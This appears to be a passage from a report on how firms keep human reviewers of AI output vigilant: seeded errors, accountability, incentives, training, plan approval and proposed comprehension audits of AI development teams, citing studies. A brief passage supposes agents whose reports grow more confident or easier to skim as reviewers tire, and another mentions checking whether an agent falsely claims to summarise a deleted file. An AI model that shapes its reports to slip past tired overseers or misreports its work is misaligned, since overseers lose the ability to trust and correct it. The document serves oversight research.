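Ten seeded errors are enough to detect a serious lapse in checking. A manager who catches 80% of mistakes will find at least six of the ten about 97% of the time, while one who catches 30% will do so about 5% of the time. If a manager checks five drafts a day and one in twenty contains a seeded error, collecting ten results takes eight weeks. Seeding one draft in five would cut this to two weeks, but seeded errors would then outnumber real ones by more than ten to one.

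The planted errors also have to resemble the mistakes the AI makes. A firm that plants only wrong totals may train its manager to overlook a missing renewal clause. Real errors that earlier reviewers missed would be better to plant, although the firm has to find them first.

The commands Anthropic planted in Claude Code were seeded errors, but each tester saw only one because the aim was to measure detection rather than sustain it. Others propose planting errors routinely. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies periodically plant errors in AI output and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers who miss a planted error take a break, move to other work or be retrained. They would also test the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file and checking whether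 it says that it can't. Neither source reports testing these proposals with people who review AI output.

Seeding can damage trust in both the employer and the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Staff who know this may hunt for planted errors and neglect the rest of the work. If nobody tells reviewers which errors were planted, they will think the AI is less reliable than it is. The firm also has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss, or it will have added errors to its own work.

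### Accountability, training and seeing the AI fail

People who expect to answer for a decision have more reason to check it. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The effect probably depends on whether people have to answer for following the AI as well as for overruling it.

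Paying people for correct answers can also reduce over-reliance. In one of the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when offered the larger sum. Smaller payments helped only a little in the film-question experiments. Both results come from single sessions, so they don't show whether people would stay careful if they were paid this way for months.

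Training is meant to teach people when an AI is likely to mislead them. Skitka's training reduced one kind of error but not the other. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a more recent lesson meant to "inoculate" people against AI misinformation. The lesson lowered their general trust in AI as a source, but particular false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before.

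Professional experience protects better against over-reliance, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. Experience takes years, and experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show what a course could achieve.

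Another approach is to let people see the AI fail. People monitor automation better when its reliability varies, but no firm would make its AI worse on purpose, so showing people past failures would be more practical. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. On book reviews, where most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, explanations improved participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make clear mistakes.

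The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggested that such lessons may fade quickly. Hardly any of these experiments followed people beyond a single session. Yan tested the trainee teachers again about two weeks later, but without AI, so the follow-up couldn't show whether they still resisted bad advice.

### Changing the work itself

All of these measures require more work from the reviewer. A firm could instead change which decisions reach the reviewer and in what form. For example, it could have people approve plans rather than single actions. Claude Code users reject plans far more often, though not necessarily because the plans are dangerous.

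In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about a plan helps people judge the work that follows from it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if one of the plan's steps changed. A third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

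People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The abstract concludes that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But neither group differed detectably from people who answered no questions, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were less likely to judge the drafts correctly than people who had no questions. The experiment therefore gives companies little reason to add either kind of question. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful than the assumption questions, although people who answered them accepted flawed drafts more often.

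Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI argue against its own answer, by showing the case for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. On the reviews, the second argument appeared with 25 answers, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less often on those answers, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Eighteen of the 25 were right, so rejecting them all would have caused more errors than it prevented. People who know an answer is doubtful also still have to work out the right one.

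*Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes that a model should warn people more when they ask about subjects they can't judge. A purchasing manager would see few warnings about delivery terms and many about tax law. In the pilot, a model given the profile of a computing expert added warnings to 3% of computing questions and to every medical and legal question. Given the profile of a literature professor instead, it added warnings to every computing question. The pilot involved no users, so it shows that a model can follow such a profile but not that the warnings help.

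Mitchell and colleagues bring together a long list of measures for people who oversee agents. They distinguish measures that rely on the reviewer's judgement at the time, such as questions before approval, from those that keep working when that judgement fades, such as breaks and audits. They recommend using several at once but did not test any. Earlier experiments provide evidence on some of them:

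| Measure | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | Tested: usually reduces the harm from wrong advice, but not in the heart-sound trial |
| Questions before approval | Tested on plans: no clear gain over asking nothing |
| Clearer approval screens | Tested: people refused more forbidden actions but took longer |
| Planted errors | Used to measure detection; only proposed as a way to keep reviewers alert |
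| Reviewing related actions as a batch | Proposed |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Proposed |
| Regular practice without AI | Proposed |
| Tracking review times and refusals | Proposed |

*"Proposed" means that Mitchell and colleagues recommend the measure for overseeing agents without testing it.*

Two of Mitchell and colleagues' ideas are new. One is to record whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, since a reviewer who never asks may have stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. That could happen if developers train agents on users' approvals, because tired users may approve whatever reads smoothly. Mitchell and colleagues also want to stop rewarding reviewers for volume and to separate reviewers from those who benefit when work is approved. The purchasing manager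 has such a benefit if signing quickly lets them go home sooner.

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits* to check whether people understand the work they have approved. They meant the audits for companies that use AI to develop new AI models. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and study it without telling the team. The team would then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, where its members would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and what the results mean. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

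At least one person on the team would have to understand each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit could lose its permission to release anything.

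Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A modest programme could therefore reveal that poor understanding was widespread in a company, but could easily miss a few badly understood projects. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors look for those projects using warning signs, such as a fall in the time people spend reading an agent's output.

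In public code from AI projects, the number of comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines fell between early 2024 and June 2026, by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers pay less attention to each line, but they may also have had less to say about longer, more routine code.

No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that teams might cram for the meeting, that auditors who depend on a company for income might go easy on it, and that staff might take the blame for a workload they didn't choose. In response, they propose short notice, independent oversight of the auditors and a ban on punishing individuals. The audits would also take experts away from other work, since an auditor has to know the subject as well as the team does.

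People who understand a piece of work can also still miss its errors. A team could explain a billing program's design perfectly without noticing that it ignores refunds. An auditor could test for this by asking the team to predict what the program would do in an unusual case, then running the program on that case.
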